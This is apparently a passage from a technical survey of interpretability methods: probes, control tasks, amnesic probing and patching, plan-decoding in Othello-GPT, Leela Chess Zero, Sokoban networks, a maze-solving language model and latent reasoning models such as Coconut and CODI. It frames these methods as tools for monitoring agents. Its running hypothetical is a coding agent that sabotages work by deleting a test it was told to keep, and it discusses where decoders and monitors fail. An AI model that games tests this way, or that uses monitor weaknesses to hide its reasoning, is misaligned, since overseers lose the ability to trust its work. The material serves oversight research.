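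*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe that predicts them. A complicated probe then scores better than a simple one only if its predictions save more bits than its extra length adds. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead recommends judging accuracy and complexity together, because a researcher can get a good score on either one alone by choosing a more complex or a simpler probe.

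The right choice of probe probably depends on its purpose. If someone only wants a warning before sabotage, the most accurate probe is best, and it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe computed the result. If they want to know what the model had computed, they need to rule out the possibility that the probe computed it instead.

A control that assigns random labels to words only tests whether a probe is memorizing words, so researchers have to design controls for the other shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will lead a model to the right answer. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among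 states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

For activation oracles and NLAs, a fair control is a similar language model that sees only the original text.

### Information that a model carries but does not use

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. Training rewards a model for its outputs and usually doesn't penalize it for carrying extra information, so a probe can score well even if later layers don't use the information it decodes.

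Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe on one of these models could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.2% of the time, against 82.4% for a probe on a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations that the models started with. When the researchers started from random ones, accuracy fell to just over 60%, but it was about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

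They also built an artificial task in which a model had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" elsewhere in half the strings at random, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word:

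| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could easily find where phrases start, but BERT didn't need that information in its last layer to predict words. Removing information about parts of speech hurt its predictions far more than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used it. The evidence is weaker for grammatical relations, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 directions in each state, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. Across all six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property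 hurt predictions.

Amnesic probing removes only information that a linear probe can detect, and Elazar and colleagues found that later layers could sometimes recover the deleted property. It can also remove correlated information. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions helps account for general damage to the model, but not for the loss of correlated information.

More recent models show the same gap between the information present in hidden states and the information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) studies a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B is processing a true statement. It uses sparse autoencoder features to compare what the probe relies on with what drives the model's output, and finds an overlap of only about 12%. Removing features in the overlap flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of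 features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, although interventions had an effect in only one region.

### How interventions can mislead

Intervening on a hidden state tests its influence directly, but may produce a state that the model would never enter by itself. Suppose a model's natural states all lie on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Combining the first number of one natural state, (1, 0), with the second number of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on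 neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention moved states outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

A toy example based on *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a pathway can produce a convincing result. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a sentence about a king and −1 for one about a queen, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both sentences, but raising it would make the model write "he". Patching the whole king state (1, 0) over the queen state (−1, 0) doesn't change the output, which is the correct result because the model isn't using this state to choose the pronoun.

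Now suppose a researcher patches only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). This adds (1, 1) to the queen state:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number has risen from 0 to 1, so the model writes "he". The researcher seems to have found where the model stores gender, but the patch created an effect that neither sentence produces naturally. Makelov and colleagues found a real case of this in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction that held up under further tests, so the problem doesn't rule out patching parts of a state.

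Researchers often use training to find the direction to patch. In distributed alignment search (DAS), they adjust a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why patching such a direction can have more effect than patching the whole state. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. In the toy example, patching the other diagonal, (1, −1), would lower the second number by 1 and cancel the first patch.

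In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction that distributed alignment search (DAS) learned from film reviews moved the answer three times as far as switching the whole review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the full switch instead of rewarding larger effects. So a larger effect is not stronger evidence, and it is useful to compare it with the effect of patching the whole state.

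It is unclear how often interventions succeed through unused pathways in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four open models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and some pushed the output directly towards an answer word when an intervention activated them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways were of the more detectable types, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful interventions worked mainly through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed similar signs. About 30% did in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, where DAS was barred from the most likely genuine directions. The low figures are reassuring, but the detector often missed pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range.

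An intervention can also change the answer just by promoting a word. In the soccer-to-rugby swap by Gurnee and colleagues, for example, adding the J-lens direction for "rugby" could have produced that answer even if the model had never chosen a sport. Changing "Texas" to "California" and getting "Sacramento" is better evidence, because nobody injected the word "Sacramento". *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar standard for planning, under which an intervention should change both the future target and the text that prepares for it.

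Interventions can miss real effects too. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering along a probe's direction for a grammatical property changed nothing at any strength, while patching in whole states at particular layers changed the model's behaviour. A backup component can also take over when a researcher disables the one that normally produces a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends looking for a pattern in which patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and both effects carry over to new examples.

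### What a failed decoding rules out

A model can't use information it doesn't have. Ravichander and colleagues therefore point out that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But it is hard to establish that information is absent, because a decoder can miss information that is present. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe fitted only on a model's interactions with an ally failed completely on the model's interactions with a rival, while another linear probe, fitted on both, recovered the same information perfectly.

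In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) ran into nearly all of these problems while looking for rejected options. The paper is a small, single-author preprint covering one model and one family of puzzles, so it can't settle whether language models represent the options they reject. It is still useful because Sion reports each failed attempt and the fix that followed.

Sion's experiment was inspired by recordings of rats at a fork in a maze, in which brain activity seemed to run ahead along one path and then the other. Sion asked whether a language model's hidden state, just before it chooses one path, contains information about the other. Each puzzle was a list of rules linking states with arbitrary labels. Two opening moves, A and B, led to separate branches with rewards at the end, and the model had to reply with the letter of the better move. A separate program worked out both branches to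 provide an answer key. Of four models, only Google's Gemma-4-31B-it did well enough, solving 48 of 60 longer puzzles.

Sion first planned to decode the final state of the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot puzzles, this was the state with the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could have found it by picking the lowest number. Sion switched to the second state on that branch, which was one of six candidates.

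The main test used pairs of puzzles with the same best move but different rejected branches. The probe scored a point only if it was right on both puzzles. Independent guessing would score 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.028. Sion fixed the method and the pass mark in advance and ran the test once, on 293 new pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's chosen letter, but no hidden states, scored 0.195. Without that baseline, a probe score of 0.15 would have looked like a discovery because it is well above the score for guessing.

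The probe's failure didn't show that the information was missing. Sion found that the same kind of probe couldn't even identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen move. The probe represented each candidate label by the model's stored vectors for its tokens, which don't depend on context. When Sion replaced these with hidden states recorded as the model read each label in the puzzle, accuracy on pairs rose to about 0.69.

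There were only two states at the second step, one on each branch. A decoder could identify the state on the chosen branch and pick the other by elimination, without any information specific to the rejected branch. Sion built a control that did this, and it scored 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe.

### Matched worlds and the 0.5 bound

Sion fixed this by splitting the rejected branch into two possible states, P and Q. In one puzzle, P leads to a reward and Q leads to a dead end, and a second puzzle swaps them. The best move and the list of labels stay the same, and the decoder has to identify which state leads to the reward. In the key condition, the model reads the labels before the rules that differ, so its hidden states at those labels are identical in both puzzles. Sion confirmed that they match bit for bit.

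A decoder that sees only the chosen move and those label states gets the same input twice, so it must give the same answer twice. If it answers P, it is right in the first puzzle and wrong in the second. If it answers Q, it is wrong in the first and right in the second. Choosing at random doesn't help, because its chance of answering P is the same in both puzzles:

accuracy = ½ × chance of P + ½ × chance of Q ≤ ½

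Any real advantage over 0.5 must therefore come from something else, such as the hidden state just before the answer, which the model computes after reading the changed rules. This rules out elimination based on the chosen branch, but a decoder could still extract the changed rules from that state and follow them itself.

Scoring the puzzles in pairs could also have produced false positives. Sion had assumed that guessing would get both puzzles right a quarter of the time. But a decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two puzzles in a pair, choosing at random which gets which, is right on both half the time, even if it has no information about the answers. In a simulation of such a decoder, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Before collecting the data, Sion switched to measuring accuracy on single puzzles against a chance level of 0.5.

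Sion also added positive controls, which check that the decoder can find things that should be there. In the first run, the decoder identified the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates only 39.9% of the time, so Sion treated the decoder's failure on the rejected branch as inconclusive. With more training data and a better layer, the decoder scored 88.6% on this control and 75.6% at identifying which state continued the chosen branch.

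On the rejected branch, the improved decoder scored 0.521. Guessing would do at least this well about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). The 95% interval ran from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect remains possible. Sion estimated that a confirmatory test with about 600 new puzzle families would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect this small, and decided not to run it.

When the changed rules came before the labels, accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 0.703. The label states could now differ between the twins, so the 0.5 bound no longer applied. But a decoder that used only those label states scored 0.445, which suggests that the final state contributed something in combination with them. Sion made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs a fresh test. It does show that it would be misleading to read 0.521 as "the model has no information about the path it rejects".

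Sion proposes four contrasts for future studies:

- **Alternative specificity:** change the rejected option, keep the choice and everything else as fixed as possible, and check whether the decoded signal changes with it.
- **Reconstruction resistance:** compare the decoder with simpler ones that see only the prompt, the choice or the candidates.
- **Prospective computation:** vary how much searching the task requires and look for matching changes inside the model.
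- **Causal intervention:** alter the representation of a possible future and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

Sion tried only alternative specificity and reconstruction resistance. A researcher could adapt both to the coding agent. The agent would get two versions of the same job, with the same instruction not to delete the test. Editing the configuration file would fix the failure in the first version, but no permitted action would fix it in the second. If the decoded signal for deletion rose only in the second version, the instruction alone couldn't explain the rise. The researcher would still need to check whether a decoder that saw only the text could tell the two versions apart equally well.

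### Which claim each test supports

The table shows what each result can support about an option such as deleting the test.

| Result | Represented | Computed | Influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoder beats guessing | Yes, but the text alone may explain it | No | No |
| It also beats control tasks and text-only baselines | Yes, in a form that is easy to extract | Some support | No |
| The signal follows the option in matched cases | Yes | Some support, if the decoder couldn't have worked it out | No |
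| Removing the information changes behaviour more than random removal does | Yes | Little support | Yes, if nothing else was removed |
| Patching has the predicted consequences, beyond promoting a word | Yes | Good support, if they depend on a further step | Yes, if the altered state is a natural one |
| A decoder fails after passing its positive controls | Evidence against the forms it can read | Little evidence either way | Little evidence either way |

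Showing that the model computed something is hardest. The change from Austin to Sacramento is good evidence because researchers knew what should follow from "California" and could check for it. For the coding agent, researchers would have to predict what a model does when it is seriously working on deletion, such as looking up where the test file is stored, and then check whether strengthening the decoded idea makes it do that.

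## Experiments on games and mazes, where the right answer is known

Games are the best case for testing a decoder because researchers can use the rules to determine every position and every legal continuation. The rules don't show, however, which legal moves a network is considering. Researchers can check a decoded plan against the moves the network later plays, but the game record doesn't show options it considered and rejected.

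### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out each disc's colour requires tracking all the flips.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the moves, without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't explain this, because the rate was only 0.02% for a version trained without any games that began with a particular opening move, one of four possible.

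The researchers then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20% of squares at every layer, while a small neural network mislabeled as few as 1.7%. A probe that flexible might have computed the flips itself, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The same kind of probe mislabeled about 26% of squares on an untrained copy of the model, so it couldn't recover the board from just any encoding of the moves. This only partly answers the objection, because training may also have made the moves easier to extract.

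The interventions are better evidence. In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the hidden states until the probe gave a different label for one square, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

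A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe was enough if it used different labels. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and the players alternate. The two ways of labelling a disc are related by

colour = owner × turn

where owner is 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and turn is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The product is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Black discs have (owner, turn) values of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These are opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white, and no weighted sum of owner and turn can give the colour.

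Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", up from about 75% with the original labels. Adding a probe's direction to the hidden states also changed the predicted moves as intended, with 0.10 errors per position. Someone who had tried only linear probes with the original labels could easily have concluded that the model did not track the board.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how much of this accuracy requires following the flips. A simple decoder that was given who had played on each square and how long ago, but ignored flips, got about 80% of squares right. A linear probe for black and white scored 74%, which is no evidence that the model followed the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the simple decoder and perfect accuracy. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and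 Søgaard (2025) also recovered the board layout from seven other language models that they trained on Othello, with up to 99% accuracy.

The Othello-GPT results concern only the current position. The model was trained on random legal moves, which gave it no reason to plan ahead. Its use of the board also has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing its internal board still changed its moves late in the game, so it probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

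*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a weaker link between the decoded board and the model's predicted move, using move sequences designed to provoke illegal predictions. On these sequences, the decoded board matched the true board better than the model's predictions did. A decoder can thus recover the correct position even when the model predicts an illegal move.

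### Moves that a network has yet to make

Looking ahead helps a network choose good chess moves. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search program, so that it picked each move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers had a good idea of where to look for a future move.

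In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers tested whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move. Starting from 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. A probe given the destination of White's first move identified White's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

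Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by patching in hidden states from slightly altered positions. Patching the destination of White's second move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. They also found an attention component that carries information from the later move's destination back to the earlier one's. Setting just one of the network's 1.5 million attention weights to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

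This is good evidence of look-ahead, but it comes from favourable cases. The researchers could use the published solutions to decide which moves to look for only because they kept puzzles that Leela solved. If Leela had been following some other line, they wouldn't have known what to look for. The set also contained an unusual number of sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in other puzzles. The patching made the right move less likely, but it did not make the network follow a different plan chosen by the researchers.

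Later work has extended and complicated the result. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a similar knight sacrifice, in which features for a rook attack on h4 were active while the model chose the knight move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used probes to look for later moves in Leela. The probes found the seventh move, counting each side's turn as one move, somewhat better than in an untrained network, but with low accuracy. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. If so, decoding a winning line would be a poor guide to the move Leela makes.

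The longest decoded plans come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two groups studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. A recurrent network carries its hidden state forward from one move to the next.

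Both groups trained linear probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. They labeled the squares by letting the network play to the end and recording what it did. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The network sometimes walked in circles before touching a box, and the decoded plan improved faster during those circles than at other times. When the researchers made the network pause for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circling disappeared, so the network had apparently been using that time to plan.

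In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the probes' directions to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route and pointed the agent or box towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random directions of similar size worked at most 34% of the time. Unlike the chess patches, these edits produced a specific new plan that the agent carried out.

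On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing a box's direction changed the action as intended 49% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% if they counted any alternative direction that did not get the box stuck. Their probe for the agent's own path had an F1 score of 72% (a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms), but edits based on it worked only 7% of the time.

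In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the network stores its plan in particular parts of the hidden state, which they could read without a probe. The parts for the agent's path affect its next action only when it isn't pushing a box. Editing the parts for box movement worked 86% of the time. The researchers found the same kind of plan in four other networks they trained independently.

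### A language model in a maze

These networks only played their game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text, with symbols for the walls, the goal and its own position. It reasoned in writing and then chose to move one step up, down, left or right.

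The researchers first decoded a map of the maze from hidden states at the end of the prompt. A small neural network identified about 70% of squares correctly. On 11-by-11 mazes it reached up to 76%, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were usually close to the true ones, but the decoded walls were vague. The prompt contains the entire maze, so the map may reflect only what the model had read. After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

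Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the decoded map explained the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze. But two of the four directions often lead towards the goal equally fast, so a faulty map would make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%).

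To decode plans, the researchers recorded hidden states just before the model began reasoning and just before it gave its answer. They trained a decoder on 3,000 trajectories to predict up to ten future steps, and tested it on another 300. The score was the share of cases in which the first N steps were all correct:

| Steps that must all be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
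|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next step easier to decode, as well as plans of up to four steps. For longer plans, the hidden states from before reasoning were more informative. This fits the loss of detail in the map, and the researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the hidden states from representing the wider layout towards representing the immediate choice.

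The decoder had to predict all the steps at once, which is a stricter test of whether the model has already chosen a route than predicting them one by one. A step-by-step decoder can use its earlier predictions to guess later ones, which can make a plan look coherent when the hidden state contains no plan. Suppose the goal is one square up and one square to the right, the agent is equally likely to take either step first, and the hidden state contains only the goal's position. A step-by-step decoder guesses "right" or "up" for the first step and then picks the other for the second, so it matches the agent's route half the time. A decoder that predicts both steps at once, guessing each separately, matches it only a quarter of the time, and half its plans, such as "right, right", miss the goal.

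The decoder could still take a shortcut by basing every step on the same clue. Suppose the agent continues straight ahead at 70% of steps (an invented figure). A decoder that predicts the first step correctly 41.5% of the time, then repeats that move for the next four, would get all five right about 10% of the time (0.415 × 0.7⁴). That is more than the observed 7.3%, so random guessing is too weak a baseline for the longer plans.

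Arghal and colleagues would also expect a larger decoder to do better if it were solving the maze itself, and they point out that it did not consistently do so. But with only 3,000 training examples, a larger decoder might have overfitted.

The interventions were less successful than those in Sokoban. The researchers replaced the model's hidden states at one of three layers with states from mazes where the agent or goal had moved. In 456 attempts, the model's action never changed. Patching every layer at once always changed it, but replacing the maze text's states at every layer is close to showing the model a different maze. So the map and the short-range plan can be decoded, but the experiment didn't establish that the model uses that information to choose its actions.

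### Options that the network rejects

People monitoring an agent would often want to know about plans it considered and dropped. The game experiments provide much less evidence about dropped plans than about current positions or chosen plans. Jenner and colleagues, for example, did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

Cruz looked for evidence that Leela considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with several promising lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose another. We would expect this if Leela had considered both, but it might also have turned to the second line only after the disruption spoiled the first.

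In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues show cases where the decoded plan starts as an obvious but impossible route and then switches to a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar revisions in 2024 but found no sign that the network held rival plans at the same time, or gave each a value and compared them, though they had low confidence in this negative result. In their 2025 analysis, an obstacle produces negative values in the hidden state, which spread backwards along the planned path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form in their place.

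A rejected route in Sokoban may therefore exist only in an early draft of the network's plan, and a decoder that reads the final hidden state before a move could miss it. These drafts are also hard to score, because the network's later moves can be used to check only the plan it kept. Sion's puzzles had a known answer for the rejected branch, but the decoder did not clearly beat guessing on it.

### What made the games easy

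Several conditions helped these experiments, and a general-purpose model lacks most of them:

- The possible answers formed a small, closed set. An Othello probe chooses among three labels for each square, and a Sokoban probe among four directions and "never". No such list exists for a coding agent.
- Labels were almost free. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games available for training a probe. Developers can label a coding agent's common actions by recording what it does next, but they will have few examples of sabotage.
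- Most of the networks had only one task. A general-purpose model's hidden states also have to carry grammar, facts, tone and whatever else the conversation requires. GPT-OSS-20B gave the weakest results, although its decoders also had far fewer training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.
- The researchers knew that the target mattered. A player can't reliably find legal Othello moves without some information about the board, or solve hard Sokoban levels without thinking about where the boxes will go. A coding agent can fix a test without ever considering deleting it, so a decoder that finds nothing may be correct.
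- The researchers knew where to look. Leela and the Sokoban network keep a separate hidden state for each square, while the idea of deleting a test has no fixed place in a language model. It could appear at any of thousands of tokens, or be spread across many of them.

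## Experiments on models that reason without words

Latent reasoning models are language models that reason step by step in hidden states without writing the steps down. They produce no chain of thought for a monitor to read, so a decoder is the only direct way to follow their reasoning. They also share some of the game networks' advantages. The reasoning happens at a few known positions, and on school arithmetic problems, researchers know which intermediate results to expect.

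### Feeding hidden states back

In an ordinary language model, the next input is the token it has just picked. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built a system called Coconut that uses the final hidden state h instead:

ordinary model: next input = stored list for the token chosen from h

Coconut: next input = h

Researchers call a state fed back in this way a latent thought. After a fixed number of latent thoughts, usually six, the program inserts a marker, and the model then writes its answer. To train Coconut, Hao and colleagues start with a model that writes out its reasoning. They replace the first written step with latent thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. Training scores the model only on how well it predicts the remaining text, so a latent thought doesn't have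 to match the step it replaced.

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) train one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, while the student produces six latent thoughts and then the answer. Training pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's only at the last token before the answer. On GSM8k, a set of school maths word problems, the small model GPT-2 solved 43.7% when trained with CODI, 44.1% when trained to write out its reasoning and 19.1% when trained to answer immediately.

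Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, repeats layers instead. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two final layers produce the output. The block receives the processed input again at each repeat. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, ran the block 16 times, which gives 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer steps per token. Huginn can still write out its reasoning, but it can do much more computation before each word than if it ran its eight layers only once.

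### Two numbers inside CODI

One group of researchers studied a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used problems that take three steps. In one, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. The size of the team is

3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens showed 8 at the third of the six latent thoughts and 16 at the fifth. The same two positions held the two intermediate results across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates. The lens did not show the final answer, 24, probably because CODI's training examples leave out the last step of the reasoning. The intermediate results were also easy to read on problems that the model got wrong.

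The researchers then patched in averages of latent thoughts from other problems. Patching the third or fifth thought lowered accuracy when those problems had different intermediate results, but did not change it when they had the same intermediate results and differed in other ways. This suggests that the intermediate result is most of the information the model uses from those positions. Neither kind of patch affected accuracy at the other positions, and replacing thoughts after the fifth with random numbers did not lower it. The thoughts at these other positions may hold something common to all the problems, or nothing that the model needs.

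Another test patched latent thoughts to stand for different numbers and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, if the fifth thought in the team problem stood for 20 instead of 16, the model should answer 8 + 20 = 28. These patches produced the predicted answer far more often than random ones did. As with "Sacramento" in the Dallas question, nobody injected the 28, so this is good evidence that the model computes with the decoded number. But the model often kept its original answer, which it could still partly work out from the question. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging over 50 versions of it, the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

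### Searching for a trace

Those problems all had the same number of steps, and the researchers knew what each step should be. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to recover whole chains of steps from more varied problems, eventually without using the correct solution. They tested Coconut and CODI, with versions of each built on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B.

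Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the latent thoughts affected the models' answers. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent thoughts. Decoding thoughts that a model can do without would reveal little about how it reached its answer, so the researchers used only arithmetic problems after that.

Their first search used the correct solution. At each latent thought, they took the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest. A program then worked backwards from the final answer, checking whether the numbers behind each step appeared earlier or in the question. It found a complete correct trace in 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 got right, and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. Even the best of five traces borrowed from other problems matched at most 8% of the time, so the lists weren't so long that any trace would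 match. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate of finding a correct trace fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step solutions.

The second search, forward chaining, does not use the correct solution:

1. At each latent thought, the program takes the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. It then lists the ways to get that result by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. These come from the question, from earlier results and from the lens's list at a nearby earlier position.
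2. To verify a proposed step, the program changes one of the numbers it depends on in the question and runs the model again. The step passes if the number at that latent thought changes as predicted. Each step gets three such tests.
3. The program starts from the step that produces the model's answer and works backwards, collecting the steps that supplied its numbers. The whole trace counts as verified only if every step does.

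In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. The number of medals given out is ten times their total. For the Llama version of CODI, the top number at the third latent thought was 17. The program found two ways to get it, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. Edits to the question separated them:

| Edit | Prediction from 22 − 5 | Prediction from 5 + 22 − 10 | Number decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
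| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The program then verified 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, which completed the trace. A single passed test is weak evidence, since the wrong formula in the table passed the first test. A correct formula can also fail if the model makes an error on the edited problem. With 5 changed to 6, the model correctly computed 16 but then answered 400 instead of 380.

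Coconut on GPT-2 gave the most favourable results. Forward chaining verified a trace for 93% of its correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% when it had to pass two and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. When Coconut was built on Llama, its rate fell by as much as 49 points. Dilgren and Wiegreffe write in their abstract that the method works for a majority of correct predictions, but in their results section they write "nearly a majority". They had to limit the test to 460 problems in which the numbers were all different and each fitted in one token.

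### When the search fails

Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model may skip steps on the problems it gets wrong, which would make it more likely to miscalculate. Another possible explanation is that some steps fail verification even though the lens decoded them correctly. Verification assumes that the model handles an edited problem in the same way as the original, but a model that is struggling with a problem may respond erratically to small changes.

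In either case, a failed search could serve as a warning that the answer is wrong. Suppose, in round figures, that a model gives 300 right answers and 600 wrong ones, and that the search verifies a trace for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The search then fails on 30 right answers and 420 wrong ones, so 93% of the failures point to a wrong answer. A successful search is less informative, because it verifies traces for 270 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so two in five verified traces lead to a wrong answer.

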